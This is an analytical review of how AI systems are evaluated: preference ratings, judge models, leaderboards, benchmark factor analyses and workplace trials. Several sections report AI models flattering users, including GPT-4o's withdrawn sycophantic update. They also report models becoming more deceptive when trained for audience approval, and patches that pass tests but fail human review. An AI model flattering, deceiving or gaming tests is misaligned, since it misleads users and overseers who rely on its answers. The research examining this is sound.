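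The team assigned the answers at random, so the higher ratings must come from the answers and not from the kind of person who seeks flattery. The evidence of harm is less direct. No outsider judged who was right in the participants' own conflicts, and the team recorded what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. But the higher ratings are a clear warning about user feedback, because the people who rated the advice were the ones whose judgement it had distorted, and the other person in the quarrel had no say.

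Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect if a developer trains on it repeatedly. Suppose a model agrees with the user in half of its answers. The developer collects pairs of answers and trains the model to imitate the one that raters prefer in each pair. If raters pick the agreeing answer in only 55% of the pairs where just one answer agrees, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and passes 90% in the 22nd. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out more generally when a bias in the preference data affects the reward model and then the behaviour of the model trained with it.

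### Length, citations and stories

Answers can also win comparisons for reasons other than flattery. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions that 102 researchers judged on a platform called SciArena. They had four judge models compare the same pairs, and estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning with the other features held constant.

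Answer length had no significant effect on the researchers' preferences, but two of the judge models, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers. The researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources. An increase of one standard deviation in that range raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judge models. Unlike the researchers, the judge models could not open the sources, so they could judge citations only by their appearance.

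Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter the judges' bias towards length, but each judge still gave the same verdict as before on at least 97% of pairs. The four judges also disagreed with one another. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a reward model, ignored length but penalised a large number of citations far more than the researchers did.

These are correlations, since nobody lengthened an answer while keeping its content the same. They still allow a version of the null-model comparison described earlier, which checks whether votes reflect anything beyond style. Hou and colleagues ranked the models again after adjusting for length, citations and unusual content. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the published one, so these features cannot explain most of the order. Unmeasured features, such as a confident tone, might still explain some of it.

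Judge models and people can differ even more on matters of taste. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models trained to reason at length with stories by earlier or otherwise similar models. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote each story. A panel of judge models scored the same stories.

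| Pair of models | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Judge models' choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge models were nearly unanimous partly because of how the team counted wins. The judges scored each story separately from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring story won. The reasoning models led by an average of only 0.41 points, but the lead was consistent enough to give them 59 wins out of 60. A reader who sees only the win rate would greatly overestimate the difference in quality.

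The students' preferences are not a reliable standard either. Two students judging the same pair of stories agreed only 54% of the time, hardly more than chance, and none of the overall differences in their votes was statistically significant. One student preferred the reasoning model in 80% of pairs, another in 37%. The judges did not reflect these differences between readers, so they were a poor guide to what readers like, though they might have been right about some stories.

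The team had chosen and tuned the judges to match human ratings of an older set of stories, where the correlation was 0.64. That set included many weak stories, which made good and bad easier to tell apart. The judges' agreement with people did not carry over to close contests between strong models. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain some of GPT-5's advantage, since its sentences were shorter than GPT-4o's. Sentence length cannot explain the result for the DeepSeek models, whose sentences were about equally long.

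A post in the newsletter thezvi describes a similar gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the post, Astra is very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly, but most users reacted negatively. This is one commentator's impression from a selection of reactions. The post also quotes mathematicians and programmers who found the model excellent on hard problems, so high grades might have reflected a real ability that casual users seldom need.

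### Models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience and then checked what else had changed. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different characters, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and in a second version also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

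Training on the simulated audience's choices helped slightly, with the trained models beating their untrained versions in 50% to 58% of comparisons. The simulated audience also closely matched real people in the one case El and Zou checked. It preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 55.9% of the time, and human participants preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

False or harmful content increased in most cases, but the sizes of the increases need careful interpretation. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The paper's tables show that these figures come from versions of Llama that El and Zou trained in different ways. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in a test set of 1,024.

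The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from roughly 17 posts to 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less truthful. Qwen started out far more accurate than Llama, so it may have had more room to gain by exaggerating, but two models are too few to tell.

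In their sales experiment, El and Zou asked participants only which description would make them more likely to buy. A pitch that promises too much can be the one they choose, so a genuine preference can carry little information about quality.

### Private tests and public votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the rules of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of answers, gave a few companies an advantage. They could privately test many variants of a model before a release and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. According to the summary of the findings in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, companies with proprietary models also received more votes and had fewer models removed, so they had more data about what visitors ask and prefer.

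According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, even a limited amount of extra data from the Arena can improve a model's results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate set of questions like those visitors ask. A gain on one test set is not the same as a higher place in the public ranking, but it does show that a developer can train for the Arena's type of question.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that a company does not treat others unfairly by choosing to submit more variants. That may be true, but fairness between developers does not make the scores trustworthy. Even if every developer tested ten variants and published the best, every published score would be too high.

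For example, if a developer enters ten equally good variants and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the variants' true score.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |

On the Elo scale, a common way to present such rankings, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of votes, a difference that voters would hardly notice but that could decide first place in a close race. Roughly 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents would leave an error of 10 points. Four times as many votes would halve both the error and the excess.

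Real variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so the winner is not chosen by luck alone. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner of ten will appear about 22 points better than the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. An evaluator can remove the other half by discarding the private votes and counting only those cast after the release. If the operator keeps the private votes, the excess shrinks only gradually as new votes come in.

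Even the half of the lead that was real doesn't help a buyer who gets a different variant. Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in the Arena and released another to the public. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the variant tested, but it was a mistake to read them all as scores of one system that a customer could use.

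*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference-based leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well a model does sustained, consequential work. Private testing and unequal data show that the ranking can favour the wrong entry, but they do not show what voters reward. The experiments on flattery and on hard-to-check answers are better evidence of that, though none of them took place on the Arena.

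In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it flattered users so heavily. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, to which the model replied that this was incredibly powerful. Chandna and his co-authors accept that optimising for feedback has led to misleading behaviour in products like this, but they attribute it to feedback from users rather than ratings from paid annotators. Users may approve of an answer simply because it is pleasant, while annotators can be instructed to check it.

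A company can withdraw a display like this only after it notices the problem, and extreme flattery is easier to notice than the slight flattery that raised ratings by 9% in Cheng's experiments.

### Whether tastes follow the models

So far the models have adapted to their evaluators. Runaway selection would also require the evaluators' tastes to shift towards what the models produce, and the direct evidence for this is very weak.

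*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied an AI agent that could choose among 11 answering styles and drifted towards those a judge model favoured. With GPT-4o as the judge in May 2026, habits the agent learned on one kind of task carried over strongly to another. An identical run in June showed no carry-over in any of eight repetitions, but the effect returned later that month in a run through a different supplier. Liu attributes the disappearance to an unannounced change to GPT-4o, but accessed the model through an intermediary, which could also have changed something. The judge's preferences may have changed in those weeks, but there is no sign that they moved towards the agent's output.

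Judge models' preference for their own answers seems closer to what the theory requires, because the same model produces both the display and the preference for it. But Chen and colleagues found that most of this preference was justified, and they did not test whether judges also favour answers from related models. They also did not follow judges across generations, which would be necessary to see whether the display and the preference grow together.

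The study of short stories offers some evidence against a shared origin. Most of its judge models were older than the reasoning models whose stories they preferred, so they can't have learned this preference by training on such stories. The reasoning models' stories were also less predictable to one of the judges, Llama 3.1, than the other stories, though they should have been more predictable if it preferred them for being familiar. Newer models apparently showed more of some feature that the judges already favoured.

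The closest evidence on human tastes is that people in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to a model that had flattered them. This could lead to a habit, but the experiments measured ratings once, after a single session, so they did not test whether people who are flattered a lot come to want more flattery.

A better test would keep the answers fixed. Researchers could ask a group of people to compare 200 pairs of old answers, give half the group a chatbot with a distinctive style for several months, and then ask everyone to compare the same pairs again. If the chatbot's users moved towards its style more than the others did, their taste would have changed, because the answers were the same. Successive versions of a judge model could also compare these pairs. Because Liu's results changed within weeks, researchers would have to run each version several times to measure how much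 its verdicts vary without a change of version.

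## Statistical studies of published benchmark scores

Researchers can look for patterns in the thousands of published benchmark scores without running new experiments. They ask whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, and whether the scores predict anything else, such as success at a different kind of task. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which scores predict such outcomes.

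Benchmark scores can correlate with one another without predicting other abilities. For example, scores on twelve versions of the same arithmetic quiz would agree almost perfectly, but an employer would learn little from them about whether an applicant could manage a shop.

The review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and co-authors, which Branford and Kraft cite, found that only about half came with any evidence that the test measured the intended ability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the review also found only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a gap between two models was larger than chance.

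### What a common factor is

Factor analysis is a way of explaining many correlations with a few hidden quantities, called factors. Psychologists use it on human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

Suppose each benchmark score depends partly on one hidden factor and partly on things specific to that benchmark. The *loading* of a benchmark is its correlation with the factor. If nothing else connects the benchmarks, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

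An analyst infers the loadings from the correlations. If two coding benchmarks correlate much more strongly than one factor can explain, the analyst adds a second factor. The calculation shows that the benchmarks share something but does not identify what, so a factor label such as "general ability" is an interpretation.

### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools, measure something that academic tests miss. Zhu used the public leaderboard of 6 July 2026 from Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same harness.

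The snapshot had enough scores for 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks, four of them economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of conversational agents from the τ-Bench family. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu set the hypotheses and the thresholds for passing them before the analysis.

Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

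If each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, the largest component accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units and the next largest for 0.91. Zhu's rule keeps a component as a factor only if it exceeds 1.57, a level that random numbers in a table of the same size reach only one time in twenty. The analysis therefore kept one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

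They did load on one factor when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three. Since no rule for choosing the number of factors justified three, Zhu treats this as a hypothesis for a later study. The choice of rule matters a great deal. Earlier analysts whom Zhu cites found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from including both weak and strong models. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 across all models, but a buyer is considering only a group whose scores on one of them are spread a third as widely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation within that group is only about 0.39. Two benchmarks that agree well across the whole market can therefore rank the leading models differently.

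In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a system called *BenchPress* predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from those it already has. Its predictions put pairs of models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, but did worse when the comparison included near-ties.

### Release date and model size

Newer models tend to score higher on Zhu's dominant factor, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A leaderboard that mixes models released months apart therefore largely ranks them by release date.

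Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark that release date could predict and reran the three-factor analysis. The dominant factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had set a threshold of a 15-point drop and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure. The margin of error runs from a 5-point increase to a 33-point drop, so these data are not enough to determine how much of the factor is a time trend. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

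Kearns (2025) had done a similar analysis with model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, he found that the dominant factor seemed to represent the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. According to Zhu, that factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release date instead because developers seldom publish the size of leading models today.

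Besides subtracting size, Kearns built a model in which size influences a system's capabilities, and the capabilities produce the scores with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor. It also predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than an established method that does not account for measurement error.

Larger and later models really are better at many things, so adjusting scores for size and date removes some differences in quality. The adjusted scores show only whether benchmarks still distinguish between models of the same size or age. A buyer choosing among this month's models needs to know that, but a regulator following progress over several years needs the trend that the adjustment removes.

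### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A set of scores can contain useful information that is too weak to count as a factor. To look for it, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven.

The simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. The gain is small, but its margin of error excludes zero. It was about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so the benefit of using three factors is not limited to economic tests.

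The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appears with linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. With tree methods, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the average predicted better than the three factors. The tree methods predicted the economic scores less accurately overall, so Zhu relies on the linear result, but the plan had not specified a method. The case for more than one factor is therefore weaker than the margin of error suggests.

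Zhu concludes that a single index captures most of what distinguishes the models, but that publishing the benchmarks separately is still worthwhile. The study does not settle whether the economic benchmarks add information that the academic ones lack, because it always used three economic benchmarks to help predict the fourth. Hiding all four together would be a stricter test. Every method predicts other scores on the same leaderboard, so even a perfect prediction could not show that the scores predict performance at work.

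### Do benchmark scores forecast other tasks?

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, went a step further by predicting scores on tasks outside the benchmarks. They took four established tests of common sense: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. They ran 23 models from six families on them and on eight other tasks that should need common sense:

- Three tasks concern people's states of mind: recognising an emotion, identifying a kind of sarcasm, and working out what somebody with a mistaken belief would think.
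- Three concern meaning that a speaker implies, takes for granted, or conveys through an indirect request.
- Two concern events: TimeDial is about time in conversations, and TRIP is about how a sequence of actions changes physical objects.

A model that is good at everything will do well on both the benchmarks and the tasks, even if the benchmarks don't measure common sense. Gevers and Daelemans therefore added tests of grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic as controls.

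Models that scored well on the benchmarks also tended to score well on the mistaken-belief task and on TRIP. Results for sarcasm depended on the scoring measure, and some models with better benchmark scores did worse on implied meaning. No correlation remained statistically significant after adjusting for model size, model family and the controls, but with only 23 models, that adjusted analysis could detect only a strong relationship.

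The ranking on a commonsense benchmark was also a poor guide to choosing a model for a task. The top three models on the benchmark and the top three on the task typically had only about one model in common. A model's position in the two rankings differed by six places on average, compared with 7.7 for two unrelated rankings of 23 models.

Gevers and Daelemans then fitted a prediction rule to five of the families and tested it on the sixth. For the mistaken-belief task, size and the controls alone predicted worse than guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores raised the share of variation explained to 48%. For TRIP, it rose from about 4% to 45%. These figures are for the best of several combinations of benchmarks, so they are probably somewhat too high. The rule failed to predict performance on emotions and sarcasm even with the commonsense scores.

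Some of the failures may come from the tasks. The emotion task had only 31 questions, so if a model's true success rate were 50%, random error would typically move its score by 9 points, and no benchmark could predict such a score well. The study is good evidence that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to which tasks its scores will predict. But it can't show how today's systems would do at a job, because its models are old by now (the newest families include Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) and its tasks are short tests with fixed answers.

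The same study tested whether revising a benchmark makes it a better predictor. Each of the four benchmarks already had a revised version, whose makers had removed or reworded bad questions. Three revisions kept the models in largely the same order, and none predicted the eight tasks better overall. WinoWhat, a rewording of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had helped to make, changed the order, but its correlation with the mistaken-belief task was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Removing bad questions can still make the scores themselves more accurate, which this comparison did not test.

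*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a more encouraging forecast. It combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models and relates that scale to METR's time horizons. When the relationship was fitted on about 60% of the models, the scale explained 85% of the variation in time horizons among the rest. Individual benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data, and SWE-bench Verified was worse than no predictor at all.

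A combined scale is therefore a better guide than most single scores. But time horizons and benchmark scores both rise with each generation of models, so they would be correlated even if they were otherwise unrelated. Comparing models released within the same few months would be a harder test.

### A check for gaming

The Rosetta Stone paper also contains one of the few direct attempts to find out whether developers inflate the scores they publicise. Its scale rests on the formula

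score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* how steeply scores rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI companies had publicly reported a score on it. They used only benchmarks created since 2024, because unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks, and they chose ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, using a shared benchmark to put both estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

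Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that companies had reported, which the paper equates to a sixth of a year of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the team randomly split the benchmarks 100 times for each shared benchmark. Gaps at least as large appeared in 10% to 37% of the random splits, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against large-scale gaming that favours some models over others. With only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily miss a modest amount of gaming, and the observed gap is in the direction that gaming would produce. The labels are also rough, since a company may train for a benchmark without publishing its score, or publish a score without having trained for the benchmark. Training for a general type of question could also raise scores in both groups.

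The check would not detect inflation that affects all models equally. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 1, so a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%. If every developer's preparation adds 0.3 to its model's effective capability on this benchmark, that model scores 57%. A benchmark with a difficulty of 1.7 and no preparation would give the same scores for every model, so the fitting procedure would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

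The choice of data may also have hidden some gaming. The team left out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as the many agents built for SWE-bench Verified. This makes sense for measuring general progress, but those systems are among the most likely to have inflated scores.

### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. In image recognition, models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, generally did well on the much larger ImageNet too. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the main model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar sets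 of pictures.

The best-known test of whether benchmark scores carry reliable information came in 2019, when Recht and colleagues made new test images for ImageNet. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate*, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed.

Recent work on language models also finds that rankings are more stable than scores. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judge models graded 1,602 runs by nine models on real scientific requests and ranked the nine in almost the same order. But two judges scored two models above 8 on the grading scale, while the third scored none that high. A buyer could use any of the judges to pick the best of the nine, but whether any model met a minimum score of 8 would depend on the judge. The judges may also share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right.

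*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses "relative reliability" for the stability of a ranking and "absolute reliability" for the stability of the scores. Estimated absolute reliability can never exceed estimated relative reliability, because a change that moves every score by the same amount affects the scores but not the ranking. In the agent benchmarks it examined, the results were too noisy to support any reliable absolute score.

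Hardt doubts that rankings of language models will stay as stable as those of image models. Developers trained image models on the same data, but they train language models on huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. The earlier experiments with restricted internet access and recited questions, in which some models fell many places, support this concern.

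He also warns against combining many benchmarks into one ranking, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two benchmarks and B beats A on a third. If a leaderboard ranks models by their average position, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two benchmarks but land between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that benchmark and its average becomes 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of positions avoids this problem, but the leaderboard's designers then have to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another.

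Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

### Ability, or practice at taking tests

Kearns suggests that even if individual benchmarks have problems, combining many of them should give a better estimate of an ability, by the law of large numbers. Errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as leaked questions in one and faulty answers in another, tend to cancel out in the average. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share, such as one caused by general practice at answering benchmark questions.

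Suppose each score depends on a model's real ability, its practice at tests, and random error that makes up 20% of the variation in scores. Suppose also that ability and practice are unrelated across models. The table shows three possible cases.

| Variation due to ability | Variation due to practice | Correlation between any two benchmarks | Correlation between the average of very many benchmarks and ability |
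|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |

An analyst who sees only the scores would find one strong factor in all three worlds, with correlations close to the 0.79 in Zhu's data. More benchmarks of the same kind would not help tell the worlds apart, since both causes affect every benchmark. Subtracting the effect of release date might not help either, because developers may have improved their models and increased their practice over the same years. In reality, quality and practice are probably also related across companies, since a company with more money can afford more of both.

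The strong factor rules out some explanations of the scores. If most of each score came from luck or from memorising that benchmark's own questions, scores on different benchmarks would correlate much less than they do. All the scores could still be a little too high, which the correlations would not reveal.

Researchers can't separate ability from practice using scores alone. With records of how much each developer trained on test-like material, they could estimate the effect of practice on scores and adjust for it, as Kearns did for model size. Companies rarely publish such records.

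To correct for unequal training, Hardt proposes in his essay that every model get the same extra training on material for the task before it is tested. If one model led only because it had trained more on such material, its lead should shrink. If the ranking stays the same, unequal training is a less likely explanation for it. Testers would need enough access to train each model further, which many companies don't give outsiders, and a short period of extra training might not make up for years of earlier training.

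A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training one copy of its own model on benchmark-style questions and another on an equal amount of ordinary material, then testing both on a range of benchmarks and on customers' tasks. If the first copy gained on all the benchmarks but did no better on the customers' tasks, practice on benchmark-style questions would be producing a common factor in the scores without improving useful ability.

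The remaining source of information is results on real work that played no part in training or in the published scores. These results would distinguish the three worlds in the table, because only real ability would improve them. The comparison needs many systems, because any two can differ for many reasons, and the systems should preferably have been released at about the same time. Even with ten systems, the correlation between score and results would have to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

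## Trials and records of AI systems at work

A researcher could test whether higher scores bring better results at work by randomly assigning workers models with different scores, giving everyone the same tasks, and measuring an outcome that no developer had trained for. The experiment would estimate how results change with score, such as how many minutes a worker saves for every ten extra points. An employer could then tell whether a higher score is worth paying for.

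The slope could be flatter than the scores suggest for three reasons, which leave different traces:

- The scores overstated the models' abilities. A model will then also do worse on fresh questions like those in the test.
- The work needs abilities that the test did not measure. A model will then do well on fresh questions, but its work will fail for reasons the test never checked.
- Workers or their firms have not adapted to the models. A model will then do better alone than workers do with it, or results will improve as workers gain experience.

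Nobody seems to have run exactly this trial, but a few studies come close.

### One of 13 models, chosen at random

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly gave each of them one of 13 language models or no model. They worked on tasks from their own field, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract, and took about 26 minutes per task on average. A worker earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an expert graded it 5 or higher out of 7.

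Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and earnings before bonuses from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute. Merali then estimated that each later year of model release was associated with an 8% reduction in the time a task took. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analysis and writing, but a statistically insignificant 4.8% for tasks with several steps and outside tools. The workers used a plain chat window with few tools, so the trial may understate what the models could do on those tasks.

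The 8% may be too high as a measure of progress between models. Merali counts release dates in months from November 2022 and assigns zero to workers without a model. If the calculation includes those workers, part of the slope reflects the benefit of having any model. Suppose workers without a model take 25 minutes, and workers with models from months 10, 20 and 30 all take 21 minutes. With groups of equal size, a straight line fitted to the four averages falls by about 1.4 minutes a year, even though no model is better than another.

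Merali also compared the time saved with the computing power used to train each model. Tenfold more computing power was associated with a 6% reduction in time, but chance alone would produce an association at least that strong in about 31% of cases. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to computing power and the rest to better methods, though this split depends on that uncertain estimate.

Neither slope uses benchmark scores. Newer and larger models tend to score higher, so the trial gives some reason to expect that models with higher scores save more time. It can't show whether scores help an employer choose between two models of the same age and size.

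On the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had experts grade the quality of answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people working alone. But workers who used a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the answers of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, and made the answers of the strongest models worse.

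Overstated ability can't explain this, because the strongest models did produce better answers on these tasks. Merali's explanation is that people pull a model's answer towards their own level. The workers may also have described the task to the model less fully than the researchers did. Either way, they had not learned to use what the model could do, which cost them money because an answer graded 5 or higher would have doubled their pay.

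Workers do not always hold back quality in this way. Merali (2024) ran an earlier trial with a similar title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or none. Using a model with ten times as much computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so two translation agencies could get quite different results from the same upgrade.

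### Losing a higher-scoring model for 19 days

The people in Merali's trials worked on tasks that a researcher had chosen. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed software developers on their own projects when a US export control directive forced them to change models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The directive cut off all customers three days later, and access returned on 1 July. Most of the model's users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro compared with Fable 5's 80.0%.

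Hua measured the effect through pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that somebody has to merge before they become part of the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add the model's name to a pull request, and Hua collected public pull requests from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Hua compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

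Subtracting the change in the comparison group removes changes that affected everybody. If the share of pull requests merged within a week fell by 2 points among Fable 5 users during the suspension, and by 0.6 points among the others, the estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a fall of 1.4 points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In the weeks before the release, their merge rates moved roughly together.

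Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 4.3, so the difference was not statistically significant. Results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest how large a difference to expect. Opus 4.8 failed 30.8% of the tasks and Fable 5 failed 20%, a reduction of about 35%. Before the release, the developers who later used Fable 5 had about 7.3% of their pull requests still unmerged after a week. If Fable 5 had eliminated 35% of those too, the merge rate would have risen by about 2.6 points on the pull requests that used it.

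Hua's estimate for pull requests that used Fable 5 was 2.7 points, with a margin from −2.6 to 8.0. It is higher than 1.4 because developers did not use the model for everything, and named it in only 27% of their pull requests after access returned. The suspension data therefore fit equally well whether the benchmark advantage carried over completely or not at all. The prediction of 2.6 points is probably too high, since developers abandon some pull requests for reasons unrelated to the model.

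The study also examined upgrades between other Claude models, which gave stronger evidence against the benchmark. Across five upgrades, the merge rate of the 1,208 developers who switched fell by 0.9 points, with a margin from −1.9 to 0.2, although the new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. In the week before switching, 5% of these developers' pull requests went unmerged. If a new model had eliminated a fifth of those, the merge rate would have risen by 1 point, which is outside the margin.

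But these developers chose when to switch, and a fault in Claude Code reduced its quality just after one of the releases. When Hua subtracted the change among developers who had not switched and weighted each developer equally, the estimate was 0.0, with a margin from −2.5 to 2.5. Developers who switched also merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with a margin from −4.9% to 10.2%. The evidence doesn't rule out a useful gain, so the title's claim is too strong.

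A merge is also weak evidence that the code was good. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the merged requests themselves, typically within half an hour, and 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. Merging shows that the developer was satisfied, but it shows little about how many hours the developer saved or whether a careful reviewer would have been satisfied too.

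Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model can already do. Nearly 84% of the developers who switched had merged all their pull requests in the week before. They also did not seem to give the new model harder work, judging by the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features. If this explanation is right, the benchmark could be accurate and the new model more capable, but a firm would see no benefit until its developers gave the model harder tasks.

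Simpler records can be misleading. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those that named Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those that named Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Most of the difference came from which developers used each model and which projects they used it on.

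### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

Hua's developers mostly approved their own work, whereas other people judged the work in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and did not know who or what had written each patch.

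The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If the maintainers approved a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the approval rates were on average 24 points below the benchmark scores. Maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' reasons correspond to the explanations above:

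- Some patches did not fix the bug, or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. The score had overstated the model's ability on the benchmark's own terms.
- Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The job required something that the tests did not check.
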